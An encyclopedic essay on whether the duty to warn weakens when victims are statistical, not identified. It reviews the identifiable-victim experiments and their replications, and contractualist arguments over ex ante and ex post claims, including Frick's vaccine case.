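# Identified and statistical victims: does the duty to warn weaken when no one in particular is at risk?

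## Identified victims, statistical victims and warnings

An identified victim is a particular person whom others know to be in danger, such as a child stuck in a well, even if they don't know the person's name. A statistical victim is someone who will be harmed, or probably will, but whom nobody can yet identify, such as a child who will fall into a well next year. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether people treat the two differently and whether they should. Most of that argument concerns rescue and money, but it also bears on the duty to warn, which is the moral or legal duty to tell people at risk, or those who can protect them, about a danger one knows of.

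The contrast goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas. He wrote that small gifts for her would swamp the post office. But if people heard that Massachusetts hospitals would get worse without a sales tax, causing a slight rise in preventable deaths, few would "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The operation would extend the girl's life only briefly, so the public in his example may well be choosing the smaller benefit. Researchers now call this the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to statistical ones.

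Schelling's essay was mainly about how to judge public spending that saves lives. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces that problem to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND finished a plan for a bombing strike on the Soviet Union. The plan gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, so it recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's economists then looked for an exchange rate between lives and equipment, and Schelling's student Jack Carlson tried to infer one from the Air Force's own purchases. Its spending on an ejection capsule for one type of bomber implied that the commanders valued a pilot's life at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9 million. Carlson thought the figure was high partly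 because the people making such decisions had often been pilots themselves.

Schelling shifted the question from what a known person's life is worth to what it is worth to make death less probable, and to whom. His answer to the second part was "the people who may die". Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million people where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, which saves about two lives. If each resident would pay ten dollars for that reduction, the city would pay ten million dollars in total, or five million for each expected life saved. Economists call that five million the value of a statistical life.

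The phrase has misled people ever since. In 2010 the economist Trudy Ann Cameron proposed dropping it because the public hears "lives" where economists mean small risks. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating statistical victims as figures in a table, which is probably worse in a discussion of warnings. Dirty air kills actual residents, who are statistical victims only because nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

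A statistical victim can become an identified one overnight. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), by the philosopher Norman Daniels, gives the example of the person who, judging by traffic records, will have a serious car accident tomorrow. After the crash, that person lies injured at a particular street corner and is an identified victim, even to passers-by who don't know their name. New information can also identify a victim. *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* classes lives as statistical or identified according to how much is known about how risks differ from person to person. A blood test, for example, can turn one of a thousand statistical victims into an identified patient.

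### What "identified" can mean

*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) begins with the case of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas in late 1987. Americans sent her family more than $700,000, and nobody asked what the rescue cost, although similar resources spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children. People knew her name and face, it was settled who would die if the rescue failed, the whole risk fell on her, and she was the only victim. Any of these features might explain or justify the response, and not every case has all four.

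Of these, knowing a victim's name or face seems the weakest moral reason. Schelling wrote, "The more we know, the more we care," and fundraisers rely on this tendency. But Jenni and Loewenstein point out that a policy of putting familiar victims first would make aid depend on media coverage. A victim can also count as identified without a known name or visible face. For example, a crowd may see someone at the window of a burning house but not know their name or be able to make out their face.

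The victim can also be settled even when nobody knows anything about that person. Suppose one bottle in a shipment of a thousand is poisoned and the bottles are already in people's kitchens. Someone in a particular household will die, though no one could say which household. If the poisoner has not yet chosen a bottle, the victim is not yet settled. This difference alone seems to affect behaviour. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory study in which people gave more to someone who had lost money if a draw had already settled who would receive the gift than if the draw was still to come. Participants learned nothing personal about the losers in either case.

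Concentration of risk is a matter of degree. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of 120 people who are likely to die in a plane crash this year. Before the crash, they are 120 of the millions who fly; afterwards, they are 120 of the 120 on board. Jenni and Loewenstein conclude that victims lie along a scale, from a small risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. Twenty-five deaths among 100 people mean a risk of 0.25 for each person, while 25 among 50,000 mean a risk of 0.0005. In their two studies, this proportion appeared to be the most important cause of the effect. It is less convincing as a justification, because the size of the group often depends on how somebody chooses to describe it. One disease might kill everyone in the tenth of a population that is susceptible, while another kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible.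 Both kill the same number of people, and Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that it makes sense to treat them differently.

Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, defends a preference for identified persons on other grounds. On this account, chances of survival have decreasing marginal moral value: each further bit of chance counts for less the more a person already has. Taking one person from no chance to certain survival therefore counts for more than taking a thousand people from 99.9% to certainty, although either act adds one expected survivor. An equally desperate person whom nobody could name would have the same claim to help.

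The last factor to separate from identification is the number of victims. Twelve miners trapped behind a rockfall are all identified victims, while the one person who will drown at a certain beach this summer is a statistical victim. Because famous rescues tend to involve one person, people can easily mistake the effect of there being a single victim for an effect of identification.

### One expected death among a thousand people

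Suppose a town of 1,000 people faces a danger, and the expected number of deaths if nobody acts is one. That number is the average over all possible outcomes, and at least four quite different situations share it.

| Pattern | If nobody acts | Each person's risk of death | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One known person will die | Certain for that person, none for the rest | 0 |
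| B | Exactly one person will die, and nobody knows who | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| C | Each person runs a separate, independent risk | 1 in 1,000 | About 37% |
| D | All die together or nobody does | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The 37% in pattern C is the chance that all thousand people escape. Each person has a 0.999 chance of escaping, and 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.37. The chance of exactly one death is also about 37%, which leaves about 26% for two or more deaths.

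Only pattern A has an identified victim. B and C have statistical victims in the ordinary sense. D fits that definition less well, because anyone with a list of residents could name everyone who would die, though nobody knows whether they will. D is a common risk, one in which everyone exposed shares the same fate, but its victims still count as statistical lives in the literature.

Each resident faces the same 1 in 1,000 risk of death in B, C and D. A resident who cared only about staying alive would pay the same to remove any of the three risks, so Schelling's method would put the same price on all of them. Residents who also care about their families or the town's survival may well fear D more. In the terms of moral philosophy, the three patterns give each person the same ex ante claim, which is a claim to protection measured by the risk that person faces before the outcome is known. An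 ex post claim is measured by the harm the eventual victim will suffer, and that harm is death in every pattern.

In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt (2017) argue that institutions do not treat C and D alike. A factory that releases poison into a river every day will kill a fairly predictable number of people each year, while one that might explode will most likely kill nobody. They argue that for the same expected number of deaths, the predictable lives usually get more care, and they find no ethical reason for the difference. They explain it partly by the difficulty of estimating low probabilities, which common methods tend to underestimate, and partly by decision-makers' rational incentives to act as if such risks were smaller than they are.

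The town example shows the problem with estimation. Suppose the risks in C and D are yearly, and newcomers replace anyone who dies. After fifty years under C, the town would almost certainly have had deaths, and people could long since have roughly estimated the danger from the burial register. After fifty years under D, there is still about a 95% chance that no one has died, which is the same record a town with no danger would have. Anyone who wants to warn people about a D-type danger therefore has to argue from how the danger works, since there may be no deaths to count.

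Lipsitch and colleagues add that loss of life that is unpredictable for one decision-maker can be predictable for a whole society. A country with a thousand such towns, each facing an independent danger, should expect about one disaster a year and can plan for it. They suggest regulation or compulsory liability insurance. Both seem sensible for factories, but they help much less when all of humanity is at risk, because there is no larger pool over which to average the risk and no one would be left to compensate.

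### How a warning differs from a rescue

A rescuer deals with the danger directly, whereas a warning helps only if people hear it, believe it and have some means of acting on it. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that decisions about identified victims usually come after the event that put them at risk, when the child is already in the well. Most warnings come before the event. In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, a collection of essays from several disciplines, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) link the tendency to favour identified people to a habit of spending on reaction and treatment ahead of prevention. Warnings are a form of prevention, so one might expect them to be neglected too.

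There is some reason to think that warnings need not compete with rescues. A hospital that can pay for either a girl's operation or a prevention programme has to choose. A notice about bad water costs about as much for a thousand households as for one, and it takes nothing away from anybody's rescue. But warnings do use up attention and trust, because people who have heard many alarms stop listening.

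Warnings also impose precautions, and here an identified victim makes a practical difference. Suppose everyone who hears the warning gives up a day's work to be safe. In pattern A, one person loses a day and lives. In B, a thousand people lose a day each, though 999 of them would have lived anyway. In D, the odds are 999 to 1 that the whole town will stop work over something that would not have happened, and that whoever raised the alarm will look foolish even if the estimate was exactly right. A person who would speak up in A but keep quiet in the other patterns may believe that unknown people count for less, or may simply think that a thousand lost days is too much to ask. The distinction matters because the second reason no longer applies when the precaution is easy to take.

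Sometimes a warning only moves the harm to someone else. If a gunman means to shoot one passer-by, the people who heed the warning and stay at home leave the danger to those who did not hear it. But a warning can prevent the harm altogether if, for example, a poisoned bottle is already in one of a thousand kitchens, because nobody dies if everyone empties theirs.

The people who hear a warning may also be different from the people it protects. Parents hear warnings on behalf of children, and police officers on behalf of strangers. When tap water poses a separate risk to each resident, the warning should go to the residents, since each can boil the water. When the danger is a weak dam above the town, residents can do little short of moving away, so the warning has to reach the dam's owner or an inspector who can order repairs. There is still a case for telling the residents. Schelling thought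 people whose lives may be saved should have a say in what saving them is worth, and they can hardly have one if they don't know about the danger.

Artificial intelligence raises the problem acutely. Some of the harms that people attribute to AI systems have already happened to particular people, whose relatives can describe them to a court or a legislature. No one can give such an account of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes deaths on a very large scale, up to human extinction. At its extreme, this risk is pattern D with everyone alive in place of the thousand. Does the duty to warn weaken when there is no identified victim? And do the identifiable harms of the present crowd out warnings of AI catastrophe, drawing attention away from it and so reducing concern or action?

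## The charity experiments: does a named victim move people more?

Most of the evidence for the identifiable victim effect comes from experiments on giving. Researchers typically pay people a few dollars, describe someone in need, and measure how much of the money they donate. But a name, a photograph and the fact that someone has already picked the recipient are different kinds of identification, and many of the experiments changed several things at once.

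### A recipient already chosen

Small and Loewenstein tried to vary only whether the recipient had already been chosen. In their laboratory study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University played a game in which everyone received $10 in tokens and half then lost it by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding what to give, and others drew it straight afterwards. Those who had already drawn gave $3.42 on average, while those who had yet to draw gave $2.12. About the same proportion gave nothing in each group (15% and 19%), but 46% of those who had already drawn gave at least half of their money, against 19% of those who had not.

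The field study used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for families in need. Researchers paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat. The letter described four families on the waiting list without naming them. Some people read that Habitat had already decided which family would get the next house, and others read that it would decide later. Nobody learned which family it was. People told that the family had already been chosen gave $2.93 on average, compared with $2.33 for the others, and more of them gave something (69.5% compared with 56.9%). Small and Loewenstein also had a separate group of 42 students rate the letters, and the charity seemed about as trustworthy and the family about as needy in both.

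The statistical evidence is not very strong. In the field study p was 0.05, which means that if the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in twenty. The laboratory result was stronger (p = 0.02), but Small and Loewenstein assigned whole groups of ten to each version rather than individual students, so something unusual about one session could have shifted the averages.

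Of all the charity experiments, these two come closest to a warning, because someone who learns of a danger often knows only whether the victim has already been determined, as when a poisoned bottle is already in somebody's kitchen. A much larger retest did not find the same result. In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) matched 1,765 online participants with real children on a charity's list, either before or after the participants made a choice. Participants could take 60 pence and leave the child 10, or take 50 pence so that the child also got 50. Among those who knew what each option meant for the child, 93% were generous when the child had already been picked, compared with 92% when the child had not. Vu and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, and their sample was large enough to detect an effect less than half the size of the one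 in the original laboratory game.

Vu and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect. If 92% of people are generous anyway, picking the child beforehand can hardly raise that figure much. The original game also let people choose any amount, and the effect there was in the amounts, so a yes-or-no choice costing 10 pence could easily miss it. The ceiling objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the whole study. Other participants saw only their own pay-off and had to press a button to find out the child's. When their interests conflicted with the child's, only 65% were generous to a child already picked and either 56% or 59% (the paper gives both) to a child still to be picked, so there was plenty of room for a difference. In an exploratory analysis this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). A modest effect remains possible, and Vu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ritov and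 Kogut in its favour, but their own results give it little support.

### One girl and several million people

The best-known experiment in the field concerns Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 159 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who saw Rokia's picture and a few lines about her poverty gave $2.38 on average. Others read figures on hunger in Africa, including more than three million children short of food in Malawi, and gave $1.14. A third group saw both and gave $1.43, so adding the figures removed most of the increase in donations that her story produced on its own.

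Small and colleagues also tested whether teaching people about the effect would reduce it. In a study of 121 people, half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Rokia's letter drew $2.83 and the statistical letter $1.17 without the lesson, compared with $1.36 and $1.26 with it. The lesson nearly closed the gap by reducing donations to Rokia, while donations to statistical victims hardly rose. Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were too generous to children like Rokia. A follow-up with 99 people therefore compared two wordings, one about giving more to specific victims and one about giving less to statistical ones, and the wording made no difference.

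Small and colleagues found a similar drop in a last study, without teaching anyone about victims. They gave 165 people one of two short exercises before the charity request. Those who had done sums about moving objects gave Rokia $1.19 on average, while those who had written down their feelings about words such as "baby" gave her $2.34. People who read the statistical letter gave about $1.50 after either exercise. Small and colleagues concluded that calculation weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating any for statistical victims. They didn't say whether identified or statistical victims were getting the wrong amount, because nobody knows the right amount to give. They also pointed out that charities may raise more in total by showing one child, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

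But the two letters differed in much more than whether they identified a victim. The letter about Rokia also told readers that any money they gave would go to her and improve her life. People who read the statistics learned about hunger and displacement in four countries, and could reasonably wonder what difference $5 would make. A donor who wanted to achieve something might prefer Rokia for that reason. Small and colleagues accept that this "drop in the bucket" explanation may account for part of the gap, and the study with the exercises was partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

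### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, examined whether identification also helps groups. They gave 247 students at the Hebrew University a story about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same in both cases. Some students learned nothing else about the children, while others learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a picture. The students then said how much they would give. These are the averages in shekels:

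| What students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identification made no significant difference for the group of eight. For the single child, the version with a picture drew significantly more than the version with no details, but the version with only an age and a name did not. Answers varied widely and each version went to only about thirty students, so the lower figures for a name alone may not mean much. Still, calling this an effect of named victims is a little misleading, because the child's face may account for most of the effect.

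The students also offered no more to save eight children than to save one. Kogut and Ritov had designed the story so that either all eight would get the drug or none would. The students therefore could not have been reacting to the proportion of the group they could save.

### Why identification might matter, and what follows for warnings

The usual explanation is that people feel sympathy for a particular person and give because of it. Kogut and Ritov did find more distress over the single identified child than in any other condition. But the other direct evidence is fairly weak. In the study with the lesson, people rated how upset, sympathetic and responsible they felt, and their ratings did not differ significantly between Rokia and the statistics. The ratings did correlate more strongly with donations among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other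 groups). Small and Loewenstein asked the 42 students in their survey about sympathy and found no difference between a family already chosen and one still to be chosen, possibly, they suggested, because people feel less when no real money is at stake.

If sympathy is the main cause, a warning about a danger spread over many people will move few of them, and explaining the numbers more carefully won't help. Surrounding one moving story with statistics may even make the warning less effective. But this applies mainly to people who hear a warning on behalf of others, because a householder who hears that the tap water is unsafe doesn't need to sympathise with anyone to boil it.

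Vividness is a separate possibility, although it often goes together with sympathy. Kogut and Ritov cite a 1996 study by Stapel and Velthuijsen in which people read newspaper reports of car accidents. Those who read a vivid, concrete report rated their own chance of becoming a victim higher than did those who read a dull version of the same information. That is closer to heeding a warning than anything in the donation experiments, because readers were judging a danger to themselves. If vividness is what counts, a warning doesn't need an identified victim. A well-described past accident, or perhaps an imagined one, might be enough.

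The third explanation, which Jenni and Loewenstein thought the most important, is the share of a reference group, or the proportion of those at risk who will die. Its prediction for warnings depends on how the danger is spread. If each of a million people runs a small separate risk, the expected share of deaths is tiny and people should care little. But if they all face one common risk, a disaster would kill 100% of them, and people might care a great deal. Sympathy gives no obvious reason to expect this greater concern, since there is still no particular person to feel for. The prediction would fail if people paid attention to how unlikely the disaster is and not to the share of people it would kill.

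Small and Loewenstein also suggested that people may have a clearer reason to act when the victim has already been determined. They compared this to an experiment by Shafir, Simonson and Tversky in which people imagined taking a bet with even chances of winning $150 or losing $100. Most would bet again after a win, and most would after a loss, but most refused when they didn't yet know the result. People seem to find reasons more easily once the uncertainty is gone. On this account, a warning that a poisoned bottle is already in somebody's kitchen should move people more than a warning that someone will poison a bottle next week, even if each danger would kill one person.

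### The effect shrinks

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a very small average correlation (r = 0.05) between identification and helping, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). If gifts followed a bell curve, a random person who saw an identified victim would give more than a random person who saw an unidentified one about 53 times in 100. The three studies with the greatest statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

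Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same experiments in 2023, using a method that tries to correct for publication bias. Positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones, which inflates averages, especially when many of the studies are small. After the correction, the average correlation was 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. They also reported a Bayes factor of 14.93 in favour of no effect.

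A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the results were about fifteen times as probable if identification has no effect as if it has the kind of effect the analysis assumed. The probability that there is no effect also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 94% confident that there is no effect, while someone who started 90% sure that the effect was real should now be about 62% confident that there is none.

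The Replication Index blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises this kind of analysis. The method averages over many models, some of which assume the effect is exactly zero. When those models get most of the weight, they pull the average towards zero, and the starting assumptions about likely effect sizes have already pulled it that way. This seems a good reason not to treat 0.002 as a measurement of the true effect. But it doesn't show that the large effects in the early experiments were right, because Lee and Feeley's average was small even before correction.

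Maier, Wong and Feldman ran their own version of the classic Rokia experiments and found no effect of identifying the victim. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, identification explained almost none of the variation in giving, at most about 0.3%.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, in which 112 students had read about one child or eight, with or without identifying details. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance. People offered no more for identified children than for unidentified ones, whether there was one child or eight, and they reported no more distress or sympathy. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists this as the only attempt to replicate Kogut and Ritov's paper and classes the attempt as a failure.

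The proportion finding has also been retested, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), who returned to a 1997 experiment in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Majumder and colleagues cite this work as a caution about the original result, so the best-supported explanation of the effect may not be secure either.

### Do the failed replications settle the matter?

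Majumder and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just earned $5 and to say how much of it they would donate. This could have hidden the effect, since people may feel less when no real money is at stake, but Kogut and Ritov found it with hypothetical gifts in the study that Majumder and colleagues were repeating. Vu and colleagues used real money and did not find the effect either. In their second study, 91% of participants were generous to a child whose name, age and photograph they had seen, and 93% to a child about whom they knew none of this. That result has the same ceiling problem as their first, but when participants had to press a button to see the child's pay-off, the figures were 64% and 66%, so the identified child again did no better.

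American internet workers may differ from Israeli students, as another reply suggests, but an online sample can respond to identification. Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, asked 1,232 people in Sweden and the United States to choose between vaccinating one child against measles and vaccinating five others, with real vaccines at stake. In the American web survey, about 46% chose the single child when they saw that child's name and picture, and about 31% when they did not. The first experiment with Swedish students, who answered in classrooms, found the opposite effect, with 26% choosing the child when identified and 37% when not. A second Swedish experiment found almost no difference. Wiss and colleagues traced the negative effect to a feeling that the one child should not get special treatment. Unlike most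 donation experiments, theirs made people compare the two sides directly, as someone setting a health budget would have to.

The strongest complaint about the retest by Majumder and colleagues is that it slightly blurred the pictures, which had mattered most in Kogut and Ritov's first study, and capped donations at $5. Kogut and Ritov's Israeli students could name any sum, whereas many participants in the retest chose the maximum. Yet with the same pictures and scale, people still offered less for children described as Russian than for children described as American. A measure that can detect this modest bias should also have detected an identification effect of the size first reported.

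The general claim that people give more to a named victim no longer has good support. Identification may still matter in some settings, because an average near zero can hide positive effects in some and negative effects in others, and the vaccine experiments suggest that this does happen. The narrower claim, that people give more once the recipient has been chosen, rests mainly on two fairly small studies from 2003, and the one large retest described here found no clear effect.

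The finding that people offer no more for eight children than for one has held up better. It appeared among Kogut and Ritov's students and again among the Americans in the 2019 retest. Majumder and colleagues find this odd, because eight dying children ought to attract more help than one. The result suggests that raising the number of people in danger will not by itself make a warning more persuasive, whether or not they can be identified.

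### From giving to warning

No one in these experiments had to issue a warning or act on one. A donor gives up a known sum to give someone else a known benefit. A person who issues a warning may lose only some credibility if the danger doesn't appear, and a person who heeds one is often protecting themselves or their family. So someone who ignores charity letters might still shout at a stranger about to step in front of a bus.

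A study of doctors offers a closer comparison to warnings, because it looked at precautions rather than gifts. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes the 1990 study, in which Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors were more likely to recommend an extra low-cost test, or a visit in person instead of a telephone call, when advising on an individual patient than when setting policy for patients in general. The doctors may have been more careful when they had one patient in mind. The study can't show which decisions were better, since extra tests also use up time and money that other patients need.

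It may be just as relevant that more than half of the participants in the experiments by Vu and colleagues did not press a free button that would have told them what their choice meant for the child. The share who were generous when their interests conflicted with the child's fell from over 90% to about 60%. Identifying the child made no significant difference to whether participants pressed the button. At least some people seem to have preferred not to know, and it is harder to avoid knowing when someone else has already told them.

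## The vaccine case: is a claim weaker when nobody knows who will die?

These experiments could not settle whether a victim nobody can identify has a weaker claim to protection, because that is a moral question. The philosopher Johann Frick answered it with a qualified yes in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). His argument rests on a pair of choices between vaccines, which Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* before arguing against Frick's conclusion.

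A virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine, and the authorities can produce only one. A safe vaccine would save every child's life, but the virus would permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine would leave most children completely unharmed and do nothing for the rest, who would die. Frick describes the risky vaccine in two versions:

- **Known victims.** It fully protects 999,000 children. Doctors know that it will fail the other 1,000 because of their genes, and they know which children these are.
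- **Unknown victims.** It gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. About 1,000 children will die, and nobody can say which.

The chance that no child dies in the unknown version is 0.999 to the power of one million, a decimal point followed by more than 430 zeros, so somebody is practically certain to die in both versions. Frick nevertheless holds that the authorities should choose the safe vaccine when they know the victims and the risky one when they don't.

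### Comparing claims one person at a time

Frick assumes contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no individual could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon developed the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, by pointing to the burden it would place on them. Contractualists therefore usually find the strongest individual objection to each option and choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

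Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recalls Scanlon's best-known example. Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room, is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Stopping them would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. Added together, their annoyance might outweigh Jones's pain. But no single viewer loses more than part of a match, so a contractualist saves Jones.

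The refusal to add comes from what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, illustrates it with a family deciding whether to move to the city so that a disabled child can have treatment. If the child would lose friends by moving but gain more from the treatment, the parents need only weigh the gain against the loss. The decision is harder if the losses fall on a healthy sibling, who gets nothing in return. C. S. Lewis similarly pointed out that when two people have toothache, nobody feels the combined pain. He concluded that the universe can never contain more suffering than one person can feel, which Steuwer thinks goes too far. Scanlon himself lets numbers decide between options when the strongest claims on each side are equal.

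When the victims are known, the vaccine choice is simple for a contractualist. Suppose, as Rüger does, that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. With the risky vaccine, each of the 1,000 children who would die loses 8 points, because they would otherwise have lived with a paralysed leg. With the safe vaccine, each of the other children loses 2. Since 8 is more than 2, the authorities should choose the safe vaccine. Someone who added up the points would choose the risky one, because the children it protects gain 1,998,000 points in total and those who die lose 8,000.

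### Two ways to measure a claim

When nobody knows who will die, a contractualist has to decide when to measure the claims. Ex ante claims multiply each possible loss by its probability, while ex post claims count the eventual victim's loss in full. On Rüger's scale, the strongest claims are:

| Version | Measure | Against the safe vaccine | Against the risky vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Ex ante or ex post | 2 | 8 |
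| Unknown victims | Ex ante | 1.998 | 0.008 |
| Unknown victims | Ex post | 2 | 8 |

In the ex ante row, each child has a 99.9% chance of losing 2 points under the safe vaccine (0.999 × 2) and a 0.1% chance of losing 8 under the risky one (0.001 × 8). Every child is in the same position, so the strongest claim against the risky vaccine is 0.008. Once doctors can identify the 1,000 victims, each victim's probability of losing 8 points rises to 1, and the claim rises to 8. The ex ante view therefore permits the risky vaccine only when the victims are unknown, while the ex post view forbids it in both versions.

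### In each child's interest

Frick's main argument starts with a case in which one child, Ann, is the only patient and her doctor cares only about what is good for her. The safe vaccine gives her a life worth 8, while the risky one gives her an expected 9.99 because it almost always leaves her in full health. The doctor should surely choose the risky vaccine. This holds as long as the paralysed leg would make Ann's life more than 0.1% worse.

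Suppose a second child is in the same position as Ann, then a third, and so on up to a million. The risks are independent, so treating one child doesn't change another's chances, and no two children's interests conflict. If the risky vaccine was right for Ann, it is hard to see at which child it becomes wrong. Afterwards, the authorities could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they had done what was best for that child given what they knew. They could not say this to the families of 1,000 children if they had known that the vaccine would fail those children.

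This argument rests on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it has higher expected value for every person than any other option. Rüger rejects the principle but admits to finding the argument "very seductive".

Another reason to measure claims beforehand is practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars and then dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. Measured ex post, his claim is based on the loss of his life, and nobody else would lose as much from a ban on driving. In a large enough population almost any useful activity eventually kills someone, so the ex post view could forbid nearly everything. Scanlon first preferred ex post claims but later changed his mind, partly because of an early version of Frick's paper.

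But the ex ante view may escape this difficulty by giving up what made contractualism distinctive. When everyone faces the same risks and benefits, the option with the best prospects for each person also has the highest expected total, so a utilitarian would choose it too. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a basic dilemma for contractualists. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) is harsher. It concludes that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

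### Someone is certain to die

Sophia Reibetanz objected to this kind of discounting in 1998. In her example, a hundred people work in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and Z will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If Z refuses, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a 1% risk of that injury, so each has an ex ante claim a tenth as strong as Z's. The ex ante view therefore lets Z refuse, although everybody knows that one worker will then suffer far more than Z would have.

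Michael Otsuka's version, which Steuwer retells, has higher stakes. A government can stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. One will cost Bob Johnson of Florida a leg. The other will release dust over California and kill exactly one of its forty million residents, a person with a rare genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify. Each Californian's risk is one in forty million, no worse than many risks people accept every day, so it seems the government should spare Bob's leg and let the Californian die. Otsuka replies that the victim's claim should count in full, because the victim is already alive and will certainly die if the government releases the dust, and only our ignorance prevents us from naming them. He would say the same if a giant roulette wheel picked the victim after the decision.

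Rüger applies this reasoning to the vaccines. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the risky vaccine will not work, but a computer fault has erased their names. The fault makes those children no less certain to die. Yet under the ex ante view, using the vaccine is wrong while the list exists and permissible once it is lost.

In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of very thick glass. Someone must tell the villain to shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the occupants. Death scores 0, a disfigured life 9.5 and an unharmed life 10. If the hostage in the ordinary box is known to be Zeta, a contractualist saves her, because she would lose 10 points and each of the others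 only half a point. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, the ex ante view favours shooting at the ordinary box, because this gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the others.

On these figures, the ex ante view would save the person in the ordinary box if there were fewer than 21 hostages. So whether somebody dies depends on how many people would suffer a minor injury, even though that number doesn't affect how bad the injury is for any of them. Frick accepts this sort of result and calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger thinks it is the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. That seems right, but if anyone could ask the hostages, they would all want the villain to shoot the ordinary box. Refusing would mean overriding all of them to save one who agreed with the rest.

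The ex post view has its own problem when harm is likely but not certain. On Reibetanz's position, as Steuwer describes it, the victim's claim counts in full only if somebody is certain to be harmed. A tiny chance that everyone escapes would then remove the protection, and the unknown version of the vaccine case includes such a chance. Rüger suggests that ex post contractualists should instead consider how likely it is that there will be victims, and mentions similar accounts by Otsuka and Joe Horton. Considering this likelihood makes no difference in the vaccine case, because at least one death is practically certain.

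Steuwer shows what such discounting can imply. Suppose polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical, which gives each resident an independent one in forty million risk of death. The chance that at least one person in the state will die is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, it is only slightly over 1%. The ex post view could therefore forbid the state government to use the chemical while permitting every small county to use it, although each resident faces the same risk either way. And if everyone would live or die together, discounting would make ex post claims as weak as ex ante ones.

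Steuwer also asks whose claim the ex post view protects. If the government takes Bob's leg to avoid spinning the roulette wheel, there will never be an answer, because no victim is ever selected. Each Californian would also have had a duty to accept so small a risk for Bob's sake, just as people should call an ambulance for an injured stranger despite the slight chance that it will run them over. It would be odd if Californians could demand government protection from a risk they had a duty to accept.

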